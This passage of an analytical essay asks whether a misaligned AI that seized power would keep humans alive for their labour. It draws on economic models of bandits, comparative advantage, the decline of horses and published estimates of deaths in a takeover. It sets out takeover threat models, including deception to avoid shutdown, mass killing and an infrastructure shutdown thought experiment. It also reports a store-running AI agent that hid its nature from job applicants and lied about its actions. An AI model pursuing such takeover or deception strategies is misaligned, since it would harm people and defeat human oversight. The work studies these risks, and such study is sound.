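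Even a ruler who shows restraint raises taxes until a higher rate would shrink production so much that he collected less. He also leaves productive property alone only if he expects to rule long enough to gain more by taxing it than by seizing it. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 coins and yields 10 coins a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last twenty years will leave it alone, but one who expects to last five will seize it. In Olson's account, an autocrat with no reason to think about future output has the same incentives as a roving bandit and becomes one.

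The economist Tyler Cowen was never fully convinced by Olson's argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objects that much of it treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. The SS is an even clearer counterexample, because it shot workers at Lublin whom it had been renting out. Olson's theory describes what a ruler would do if he wanted wealth and calculated well, so it applies to an AI only to the extent that the AI does the same.

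### Thompson's four cases

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson imagines a misaligned AI that is far more capable than any human, cares nothing for human welfare, and wants zinc to make paperclips. People have the zinc, and the AI will buy it or steal it, whichever costs less. Thompson then makes humanity's position worse step by step.

**Sanctions.** If governments can still punish the AI, for example by cutting its electricity, it will trade rather than steal as long as it would lose more from the punishment than it would gain from the theft. But people will carry out the threat only if punishing the AI would hurt them less than accepting the loss. The AI can therefore get away with small thefts, and with larger ones if punishing them would do people even more harm.

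If the AI is too strong to punish but other AIs are just as strong, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. An AI that cares enough about the future will then "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Workers at Potosí benefited similarly because they could flee to other mines. The protection fails if the AIs agree not to compete, or if the rival takes just as much. It would also do little for people who maintain a power station, since they can't take it with them.

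If there is only one AI, or people can't leave, the AI has a monopoly and is in the position of Olson's stationary bandit. This case is the closest to the argument from dependence.

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take from people, so it gains nothing by sparing them for later. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves the AI little to steal. It can then get more only by paying in advance. Suppose buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI, and ignoring people and looking elsewhere is worth 30. The AI will pay in advance if it values a gain in the next period at 60 percent or more of the same gain now.

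The idea of making an AI pay in advance for goods comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. It works only if the AI can seize goods but can't force people to produce them. The rubber companies in the Congo forced men to produce rubber by holding their families hostage. People would also have to withhold goods together, because an AI that could get zinc from their neighbours would not need to pay anyone in advance.

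### When taxing beats taking everything

In the monopoly case, Thompson compares an AI that taxes people every year with one that takes everything at once. His condition uses four quantities:

- *S* is what the AI gains in the first year by taking everything.
- *s* is what it gains in each later year, which is much less because people who have lost everything produce less.
- *T* is what it gains each year from a tax that leaves people a reason to keep working.
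- *d* is its patience, a number between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.9, a gain of 100 next year is worth 90 to it now.

Taxing forever is worth *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*). Taking everything is worth *S* in the first year and then *s* in every later year, or *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). The AI prefers to tax if

*T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives *T* ≥ *S* − *dS* + *ds*, which rearranges to

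*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left-hand side is what the AI would lose next year by having ruined its workers, discounted for the delay. The right-hand side is what it gives up this year by taxing them instead of taking everything.

With invented values of *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the condition is 90*d* ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if *d* is at least about 0.67. An AI with *d* = 0.95 would value taxing at 800 and taking everything at 290.

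Thompson thinks an AI would probably be patient enough. Unlike a human, a digital system can keep backup copies and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He suggests it might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule, as some kings did, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more.

Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the same case. A slave-owner has a right to everything the slave produces, so a patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education wherever they increased the long-run value of the slave's work. He thinks the AI's self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty.

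That protection may be weak. Fenoaltea's theory implies that cruelty isn't always gratuitous, because pain can be the cheapest way to get hard work out of someone. The model also treats humanity as a single source of zinc, but the mine owners of Potosí and the rubber companies of the Congo used up individual workers because they could replace them cheaply.

In this model, however, an AI can take everything people have without killing them all. The later gain *s* comes from survivors who go on producing a little. Killing them would forfeit *s*, so as long as the AI needs any human work, it gains more by robbing people than by exterminating them. It might still kill people it considered dangerous, as the Mongols did at Balkh.

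### A patient AI that expects to replace its workers

In Thompson's model, the AI never stops needing people. The following extension, which is not in his paper, adds a chance *r* each year that machines replace the human workers, whose work is then worth nothing to the AI.

A gain next year now counts only if the AI still needs the workers, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. The AI therefore multiplies next year's gain by *d*(1 − *r*) instead of *d*, and its condition for taxing becomes

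*d*(1 − *r*)(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With the same invented numbers, *d*(1 − *r*) has to be at least 0.67.

| Yearly chance of replacement (*r*) | *d*(1 − *r*), if *d* = 0.95 | Value of taxing | Value of taking everything | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 800 | 290 | Taxes |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 276 | 159 | Taxes |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 93 | 113 | Takes everything |

The AI switches to taking everything when *r* reaches about 0.3, an average wait of a little over three years for the machines. More patience would raise this threshold only slightly. Even an AI that valued next year as much as this one would take everything if *r* were above one-third.

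A long-lived AI may therefore act like a short-term robber. Thompson is right that such an AI could have a very long future, but its workers may be useful for only a small part of it. Olson's king robs his subjects when he expects to lose his throne soon. An AI could be secure in power and still rob its workers because it expects them to lose their value.

The result also depends on what *S* consists of. The extension assumes that the AI can no longer take *S* once the machines arrive. That makes sense if *S* comes from working people to exhaustion, since the extra work has no value once machines can do it.

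But *S* might instead consist of land, metal or power stations, which the AI could take just as easily later. It would then do best to tax people until the machines were ready and then seize everything. With *r* = 0.4, this plan is worth about 181, compared with 113 for taking everything now. With *d* = 0.95, waiting is better for any *r*, because each year the AI waits, it collects 40 in tax and loses only 5 from delaying a seizure worth 100. Thompson compares only permanent taxing with immediate theft, which is enough when nothing changes over time. Once the AI expects to replace its workers, they can infer little about its later behaviour from good treatment today.

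The AI can also influence *r* by choosing how much to spend on robots. Robots are expensive to build and pay off later, so a more patient AI is more willing to invest in replacing its human subjects, although its patience also makes it rule them more gently.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that AI plans ahead. They start from the writer Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. In their model, families of AI systems compete to multiply. Systems in the same family share software and infrastructure, so they tend to fail together, and people help to restore them. Helping people uses up some of an AI family's resources, but the family can still benefit if people restore the helpful systems first.

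Dependence on people doesn't alone give an AI enough reason to help them. If people restore helpful and unhelpful systems alike, the helpful ones carry the burden and their competitors share the benefit. The same problem would weaken Thompson's encompassing interest if many AIs relied on the same human workers, because each would gain from overworking them and bear only part of the loss.

Helping AI systems also stops benefiting people once the systems become good enough at restoring themselves. They may invest in this ability, or they may become so numerous that the help people can offer each one hardly matters. But in Lo and Zhao's model, while AI systems can't restore themselves at all, human decline weakens them too, which prevents them from driving the human population to zero. These results come from equations, and the strength of each effect in the real world is unknown. They support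 the argument from dependence, but only for the period before AI is self-sufficient.

### Comparative advantage and the fate of horses

Some economists would object that an AI could still gain from human work even after machines could do every job better, because of comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo formalised in 1817. Econlib illustrates it with a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at everything, including winding yarn onto bobbins. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because doing so would take the master away from the loom.

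Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 chips or dig 20 kilograms of ore, while a person can make one chip or dig 10 kilograms. In the time it takes to dig one kilogram, the machine could make five chips, but the person could make only a tenth of a chip. The AI therefore gets more of both by leaving the digging to people. Thompson relies on this argument to explain why a superintelligent AI would want human output. Its computing power might be better used for designing spacecraft than for mining zinc.

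The argument shows how to divide work among a given set of workers, but not that all of them are worth keeping. Suppose the land and electricity that support one person could instead run a second machine that digs twice as much ore. The AI would gain by replacing the person, even though it could still use comparative advantage to choose the person's job in the meantime. Ricardo's principle also compares trading only with leaving each other alone, so it doesn't rule out the stronger party taking what the weaker one has.

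In a passage quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, Yudkowsky writes that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage did not keep horses from being sent to the glue factory once there were cars. He adds that it did not guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land.

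He and Soares argue more broadly in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book, that an AI could almost certainly get more of whatever it wanted by putting the matter and energy that humans require to some other use. Even if it did need humans, they add, it wouldn't need the people now alive, or need them to be free and happy. Farmers need chickens for eggs, so they have bred birds that lay faster and keep many of them in miserable conditions because that is cheapest. Some people press farms to treat chickens better, but they do so out of concern for the chickens rather than a need for eggs.

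The argument is strongest for an AI with advanced technology and plenty of time, and much weaker for the first years after a takeover, when the AI would have to use whatever already existed. Billions of people already exist, with hands, training and a food supply, while better workers would still have to be built. The comparison with chickens matters more for this early period, since it shows that being needed by a captor guarantees little about how people would live.

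Horses show what can happen to workers when their work is no longer needed. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the American decline at 85 percent between 1910 and 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief used the example of horses in 1966 to warn about human jobs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the remaining horses are kept because people like them, and that people could count on being kept for the same reason only if an AI cared about them.

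The historian Matthew Lowenstein, who presented a paper on horses and AI at the Hoover Institution, points out that railways increased the demand for horses, because the growing traffic still needed transport to and from the stations. Some people had expected canals, railways and even bicycles to make horses obsolete, but demand collapsed only when trucks, farm machinery and better roads could replace horses in nearly everything they did. If AI follows the same course, human labour could become more valuable for years before it loses its value, so rising wages would be poor evidence that people were safe.

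The number of horses fell over fifty years, which is longer than a horse lives, so owners could have caused most of the decline by breeding fewer foals, although they certainly slaughtered many horses too. An AI that had no further use for people might also let their numbers fall slowly, if it didn't need the land soon. Unlike horses, people start out with property, governments and armies, and what happens to them depends partly on whether they still control these when their work loses its value.

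### How many people would die?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He considers three causes of death. The largest is industrial expansion, in which AIs cover the Earth with factories or boil the oceans, and people die as a side effect. He puts the chance of extinction from this at 15 percent. AIs might also kill many people during the takeover, because this could make it more likely to succeed. If expansion did not wipe everyone out, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. The third cause is an AI that actively wants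 people dead, which he estimates adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction.

Human labour plays almost no part in his reasons for expecting survivors. He mentions only that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a transitional period. His main reason is that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI might accept that if it cared about people even slightly, or if it expected some other powerful being, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them.

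Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 percent chance that such a motive would save most people from the expansion. One reason it might fail is that a month's delay is a large loss to an AI that cares mainly about the near future. Thompson's argument and Greenblatt's therefore both depend on the AI being patient, but Thompson's AI spares people because they are useful, while Greenblatt's spares them because it gives up almost nothing by doing so.

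One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, rather than 85. At 15 percent, Greenblatt's 70 percent falls to 12. Neither estimate of that chance rests on much evidence, so the expected number of deaths depends largely on a guess about what AIs would care about.

Another critic objects that Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest survive. The critic argues that people would fight back if AIs began to destroy the environment, and the AIs would either lose or wipe people out to remove the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. An AI strong enough to kill half of humanity would probably be strong enough to kill everyone. The critic expects a takeover to kill about 89 percent of people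 on average, almost entirely because of outcomes in which nearly everyone dies.

History gives some reason to doubt the critic's argument. Captors have often killed a large share of a population and kept the rest alive, as the Mongols did in several cities and as the rubber companies may have done in the Congo. But those captors wanted the survivors' work or taxes, so partial killing is most plausible while an AI still depends on people. The critic's argument becomes stronger once the AI no longer needs them.

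### Labour and influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human work to function. If AI gradually replaced that work, people could lose their influence even if no AI planned to seize it.

Governments depend on their citizens in several ways. A state funded by income taxes has a reason to educate people and keep them productive. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, and he can't mistreat the population they come from too badly, because they might refuse orders or let someone else overthrow him. Officials can use their judgement when they apply a harsh law. An AI that collected the revenue, guarded the streets and processed the paperwork would remove all of these limits at once.

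The economy works in a similar way. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. In the United States, workers have received roughly 60 percent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first grow richer while losing influence, perhaps living on government payments, but might later be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably.

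Their closest existing example is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Such governments need less from their citizens, can buy the loyalty of powerful groups, and tend to be less answerable to the public. This supports the argument, although oil states differ from their neighbours in other ways, and their rulers still rely on human soldiers and officials.

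The history of coerced labour shows that workers don't gain influence just by being needed. The Spanish Crown depended on Andean miners for more than two centuries, yet mine owners defeated the king's order to pay drafted men equal wages. Workers gain influence when they can withhold something their rulers can't quickly get by force or from someone else. The ore carriers of Potosí couldn't do this, but the Mamluks could, and they took over Egypt.

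If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the order in which machines replace people matters a great deal. In Thompson's terms, people are safest while their governments can still punish an AI, and that ability depends on soldiers, officials and tax revenue. Machines might replace the soldiers and officials while AI systems still needed electricians and miners, who would then no longer have a government that could protect them.

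## Where does the comparison between conquerors and AI fail?

An AI that held people captive would differ from Timur or the SS in how it learned, how closely it could watch its captives, how many workers it needed and why. Most of these differences would make people less safe than the precedents suggest, but a few would make them safer.

### Learning a trade once

A Mongol prince who wanted more brocade weavers had to wait for each one to learn the craft from childhood. AI systems can share what they learn because their skills are software. Once one robot can repair an electrical transformer, its makers can copy the skill to every robot of the same design.

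Robots still have to learn a skill from someone first, and companies are already paying for lessons. Komando (2026) reports in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* that a staffing app pays people to wear a camera while they do housework, because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet. In Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, the customers pay nothing and the lab gets video of the repairs from wearable sensors. A captive potter could try to bargain before he taught anyone, but these workers sell their tacit knowledge a few hours at a time while they are still free, and the buyer can easily replace anyone who refuses.

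Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee have debated how soon this could make AI self-sufficient. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026 that it might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In their conversation, Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

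They disagree most about robots' bodies. Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough hands, since picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. The robots would also have to be cheap and last for years. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and breaks down after a few days. Even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion affordable robots.

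Lee is cautious partly because one of his own forecasts was wrong. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that small robots that deliver lunch seemed about to be everywhere. The robot company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are not very useful mainly because their software is too weak. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful almost at once. On Lee's view, an AI could copy a plumber's skill a million times but would still have to wait for enough robots to use it.

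According to Lee, thousands of people in Taiwan's chip factories each know something very specific, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a certain fault. Copying helps less with this knowledge, because what works on one machine may not work on the next. AI Impacts adds that other organisations have found this expertise hard to reproduce, although they presumably had good commercial reasons to try.

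Lee also questions whether automating these factories would pay. It would save some wages, but the machines might not run any faster, and he suspects that most of the routine work is already automated. Cotra answers that the main gain would be more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so making it easier to open new plants would be worth a lot. Lee accepts this, but wonders whether expertise is the obstacle to new plants. If so, companies have a strong reason to record what the experts know, though we still wouldn't know how long that would take.

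The periods when captors depended on captured experts give Cotra some support. Captors learned fastest when they already understood most of what they saw, as Soviet engineers did with the V-2. An AI would start with the textbooks and the science, so it would be more like the Soviet engineers than the Japanese lords who wanted porcelain.

AI's dependence on people could also end quickly once robots work well. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, one that started at a hundredth of the size of today's economy would reach today's size in less than seven years. But the estimate is for an economy that already runs without people, so it doesn't cover how long it would take to build one.

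It is fairly certain that copying makes people less safe, because it removes the slowest step in replacing a craftsman, though how much time this saves is very uncertain.

### A voice in the worker's ear

Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could in theory run a society where people wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly what it told them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

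Past craftsmen had some protection from force because skilled work was hard to supervise, but an AI that knew every trade could easily watch each worker.

Earpieces could also make the craftsman unnecessary. If an AI can talk an untrained person through replacing a pump, it no longer needs a technician for the job. It needs only someone to do the manual work, which would make the technician as easy to replace as an ore carrier at Potosí.

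Some work would be hard for unskilled people to do even with an AI instructing them. Clear instructions don't steady a frightened person's hands, and nobody learns to weld well just by listening. People whose skill lies in touch and practice would probably keep their protection longer than people who mainly know what to do next.

Two businesses set up by Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, give an early idea of what working for an AI is like. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, runs a café and sends the staff instructions on Slack. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore,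 2026) reports that Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. The lab blamed the limit on how much text the model could process at once, which caused earlier orders to drop out of that text.

An AI agent called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco and can watch it through security cameras. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna warned the employee and arranged extra training, but took no further action until the lab told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

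In both places the staff or the lab had to make up for the manager's mistakes, much as the policemen who ran Tupolev's bureau depended on prisoners who knew far more about aircraft. Cameras don't help a supervisor much if it forgets what it is looking for. But these faults, mostly of memory, are specific to particular models, and an AI capable of taking over the world would presumably have overcome them.

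Cheap supervision makes skilled people less safe than past craftsmen were. This is very likely for work that a camera can follow, and less likely for work that depends on touch.

### Thousands of workers or tens of millions?

The Mongols could send a thousand weavers from Herat to Besh Baliq to make brocade there, but no captor could relocate the chip industry this way. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng notes that every advanced chip depends on machines that only ASML makes, and that ASML needs more than 5,000 suppliers. Those suppliers in turn need mines, power stations and transport.

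Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She and Lee disagree about how far automation could reduce that number before robots could do everything. Cotra can imagine millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with only thousands of people left to do what the robots can't. She compares these people to workers in almost fully automated factories who move things between machines.

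Lee thinks it would take far more people, probably tens of millions, though he says he doesn't know the exact number. He mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. A robot might do 99 percent of such a job, but a person would have to be there for the rest. If an AI needed a mineral from a mine in Chile, it would need someone at that mine.

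The answer also matters to everyone else. Suppose each worker needs nine other people to provide food, housing and medical care and to raise the next generation. This ratio is invented, but it shows how different the two positions are.

| Workers the AI needs | Workers and the people who support them | Share of a world population of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | Less than 0.001 percent |
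| 1 million | 10 million | About 0.1 percent |
| 50 million | 500 million | About 6 percent |

Even with 50 million workers, the AI would have no direct use for more than nine people in ten. But it would be hard to kill the others without also killing workers, who would live in thousands of places and share roads, farms and hospitals with their neighbours. If the AI let a country starve, for example, it would lose the miners there too. Needing a large number of workers would therefore protect many more people than the table suggests.

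If the AI needed only 5,000 people, it could house them in one guarded place, as the Soviets did with the Germans on Gorodomlya, and let the rest of the economy collapse. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough, so the AI might not need force. If the work took no special skill, these people would have little bargaining power, because the AI could replace them with any of billions of others.

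The number also depends on how many AI systems have to keep running. Some people think a small AI population could run on salvaged chips and solar panels for years while it slowly rebuilt industry. Others reply that its robots would break down within weeks or months without spare parts from a working economy.

AI depends on a worldwide economy, which for now makes people much safer than the inhabitants of a captured city. This is the best-supported difference in people's favour, but it will probably shrink. Cotra would like someone to map every step in producing AI, count the people each step requires and track the total over time. Lee would use the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easily people can repair them as a rough sign of progress. He expects specialised machines to leave a small part of most jobs to people, so rapid automation without many humanoid robots would suggest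 that AI still needed human workers.

### Weapons that can't sort people

The Mongols could keep weavers and kill their neighbours because soldiers could march everyone outside the walls and ask each person's trade. An AI without a large force of robots or obedient soldiers might have no way to sort people like this. It might be able to start a pandemic, but the virus would infect electricians as readily as anyone else.

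This would make mass killing harmful to an AI that still needed tens of millions of people. It could not easily vaccinate so many workers in advance, and the attempt might reveal the plan. Sheltering a few thousand would be much easier. The protection people get from the crudeness of these weapons therefore again depends on how many people the AI would need, which is uncertain.

The comparison also depends on the AI recognising what it would lose by killing the workers it needs. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people if they take over, because they would find it harder to secure power in other ways. Failed attempts could also kill many people. He adds that if there were many rogue AIs, one of them would be more likely to benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. An AI weak enough to need such methods would probably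 also still depend on human workers, but it might kill them anyway and destroy itself as a result.

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock describes how a superintelligent AI could kill almost everyone without choosing whom to kill. He doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios and offers this one as a thought experiment. The AI spends a century making people rely on it for everything, then switches itself off. Power, water and transport stop, and 95 percent of people die within months. The AI later restarts and hunts down the survivors. Robots can already do all human work by the time of the shutdown, so there are no human workers for the AI to spare.

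As long as AI needs a large human workforce, weapons that kill indiscriminately probably make a deliberate massacre less likely. But they also make useful people more likely to die if a massacre happens. Nobody can say with much confidence which effect would matter more.

### Needs that come to an end

Conquerors wanted taxes, soldiers and fine cloth for as long as their dynasties lasted. A captive who was no longer useful for one purpose could often serve another, even if only by paying taxes.

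Captives could also join the society that held them. The Mamluks arrived as enslaved boys, converted to Islam and ended up ruling Egypt. Hans Ziegler came to New Jersey in military custody and became an American citizen. Over several generations, a captive's descendants could marry into the local population until nobody treated them as foreign. People could adopt an AI's aims and serve it loyally, but their families could not merge with AIs through marriage and children.

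Cotra describes how human work would lose its value in another post for Planned Obsolescence. She defines three stages for any industry:

- *Adequacy* is the point when machines can keep the industry going at all without people, however slowly.
- *Parity* comes when removing the machines would reduce progress more than removing the people.
- *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would increase output, because they are no longer worth the trouble of dealing with them or the cost of their food.

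Chess has already reached the last stage. A person working with a chess program can do no better than accept all its moves.

Applying these stages to the whole business of making and running AI shows that the argument from dependence treats adequacy and supremacy as the same date. At adequacy, an AI could survive the loss of every human being, so people could no longer threaten its survival by refusing to work. It would still produce less without them, perhaps far less, so it would have some reason to keep them at work until supremacy.

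Cotra expects the stages to follow one another quickly. For AI research, she thinks adequacy is very close, with parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could probably learn physical skills from a tiny fraction of the data that today's systems need. Reaching the same stages in mining, power and chip production would then mainly require using AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Lee's doubts about robots apply here too, and if they are correct, people would stay useful for longer.

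This difference makes people less safe, and we can be surer of it than of the others. Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when AI would stop needing people. If it did, being useful would no longer protect anyone, and people's survival would depend on the AI's goals.

### Without hatred, pity or custom

The SS killed skilled workers whom the German army needed, because its leaders treated the murder of the Jews as a goal in itself. An AI would probably have no comparable goal. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that AIs would actively want to kill people, but he puts the chance that such a wish would cause many deaths at about 8 percent. People feature heavily in the material that AIs learn from, so training might accidentally leave an AI with strong preferences about them. He expects that an AI would usually settle on something less specific if it thought these preferences over.

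People would be safer under an AI that did not hate them while they were useful, but it could still have other motives for killing them. The Mongols at Balkh and the SS at Lublin killed useful captives partly because they feared a revolt, and an AI could calculate that it faced the same risk. Greenblatt mentions that an AI that had taken power but was not yet completely secure might kill most people to keep that power.

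Pity, custom and shared religion sometimes restrained human captors, but an AI might be indifferent to all of them. The Mongols let the clerics of Samarkand, and the people under the clerics' protection, stay at home. Ulugh Beg let Muslim captives leave his grandfather's capital, apparently because they shared his religion. Selim sent Cairo's builders home after they told him about their families. He had no more work for them, but he could easily have ignored their request.

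An AI might also care about people to some extent. Greenblatt puts the chance of a fairly strong motive to keep them alive at about 30 percent, and he thinks much weaker motives are likely. But an AI with only a slight concern for human life could satisfy it with very few resources. He suggests that it might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies as software. Either way, the survivors could not return home, as the captives whom Selim released did. By his estimate, keeping only the software copies might take about a trillionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, much less than preserving the Earth would take.

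So an AI's lack of human feelings probably helps people while the AI needs them and harms them afterwards. This is only a guess, because it depends on the goals of systems that don't exist yet.

### A captor that people can switch off

Most of these captors had already won when they forced people to work. An AI might need human labour long before it had won, while people could still shut it down, and open force would give them a reason to do so. It would do better to pay people, persuade them or hide what it was doing. The Soviets had a similar choice in Germany, where they offered rocket engineers good salaries at first and used force only when they decided to move them to the Soviet Union.

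Stock argues that a hostile AI would choose deception, because people who believed machines served them would cause less trouble than slaves. The AI would encourage them to build power stations, make chips, mine rare earths and install monitoring devices everywhere. He points out that people are already doing all of this. Companies build data centres to make money, so this isn't evidence of deception, but it does suggest that an AI could gain a great deal by not interrupting them.

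AI agents already hire people openly. Luna and Mona both advertised for staff. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) describes how the café's main agent read CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. However, daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI when it judged that this would make them less likely to take the job. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a register of incidents, adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

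Luna's employees were much better protected than any captive. Andon Labs was their legal employer, guaranteed their pay and could overrule the AI. The lab was also paying for the experiment. Luna had not made a profit by August, though the lab had told it to.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks. Semafor reported that it had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when it was running low.

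The real market was much smaller. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303. The home page gave the number as 12,049, which was exactly the total number of workers sought in those 303 listings. A single listing might seek 500 people for a social media task. About a third of the listings were posted through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, so this doesn't show that an AI decided to post them.

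Mehta and Deshkumar also counted almost 51,000 applications. The median listing received 29, and the median price was $25 per worker. Few applicants seem to have got work. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) later found similar results in 779 tasks from the end of May. All but one came from RentAHuman, as two rival sites were almost empty. More than half of the tasks had already been cancelled. Only 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or a bot, and these came from just 20 account names. Nobody had verified the labels.

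About half of the 779 tasks required someone to do something in the physical world. Photographs were required for 37 percent, and proof of the worker's identity for 31 percent. A distant employer can use such requirements to check simple work without sending anyone to watch, and much of the burden falls on the worker. A photograph can show that a parcel arrived, but it is much weaker evidence that someone repaired a transformer properly.

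These reports show that an AI agent can find people willing to do physical tasks without threatening anyone, and that far more people want the work than can get it. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. With so many applicants, a single worker's refusal would hardly matter. The reports don't show that an AI could secretly hire the workforce for a power station or a chip factory, where thousands of people would have to work together for years and governments would take an interest.

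People would be safer from violence while an AI had to hire them, and they could turn down a job if they had a better option. They might also be less able to resist. The weavers of Herat knew who had captured them, but someone who accepts a $25 task through a website may not know whether the customer is a person or what the task is for. According to Y Combinator, which backs RentAHuman, the company's live projects include collecting data for AI and robotics companies, so some people hired through it are helping to train machines to do physical tasks without them.
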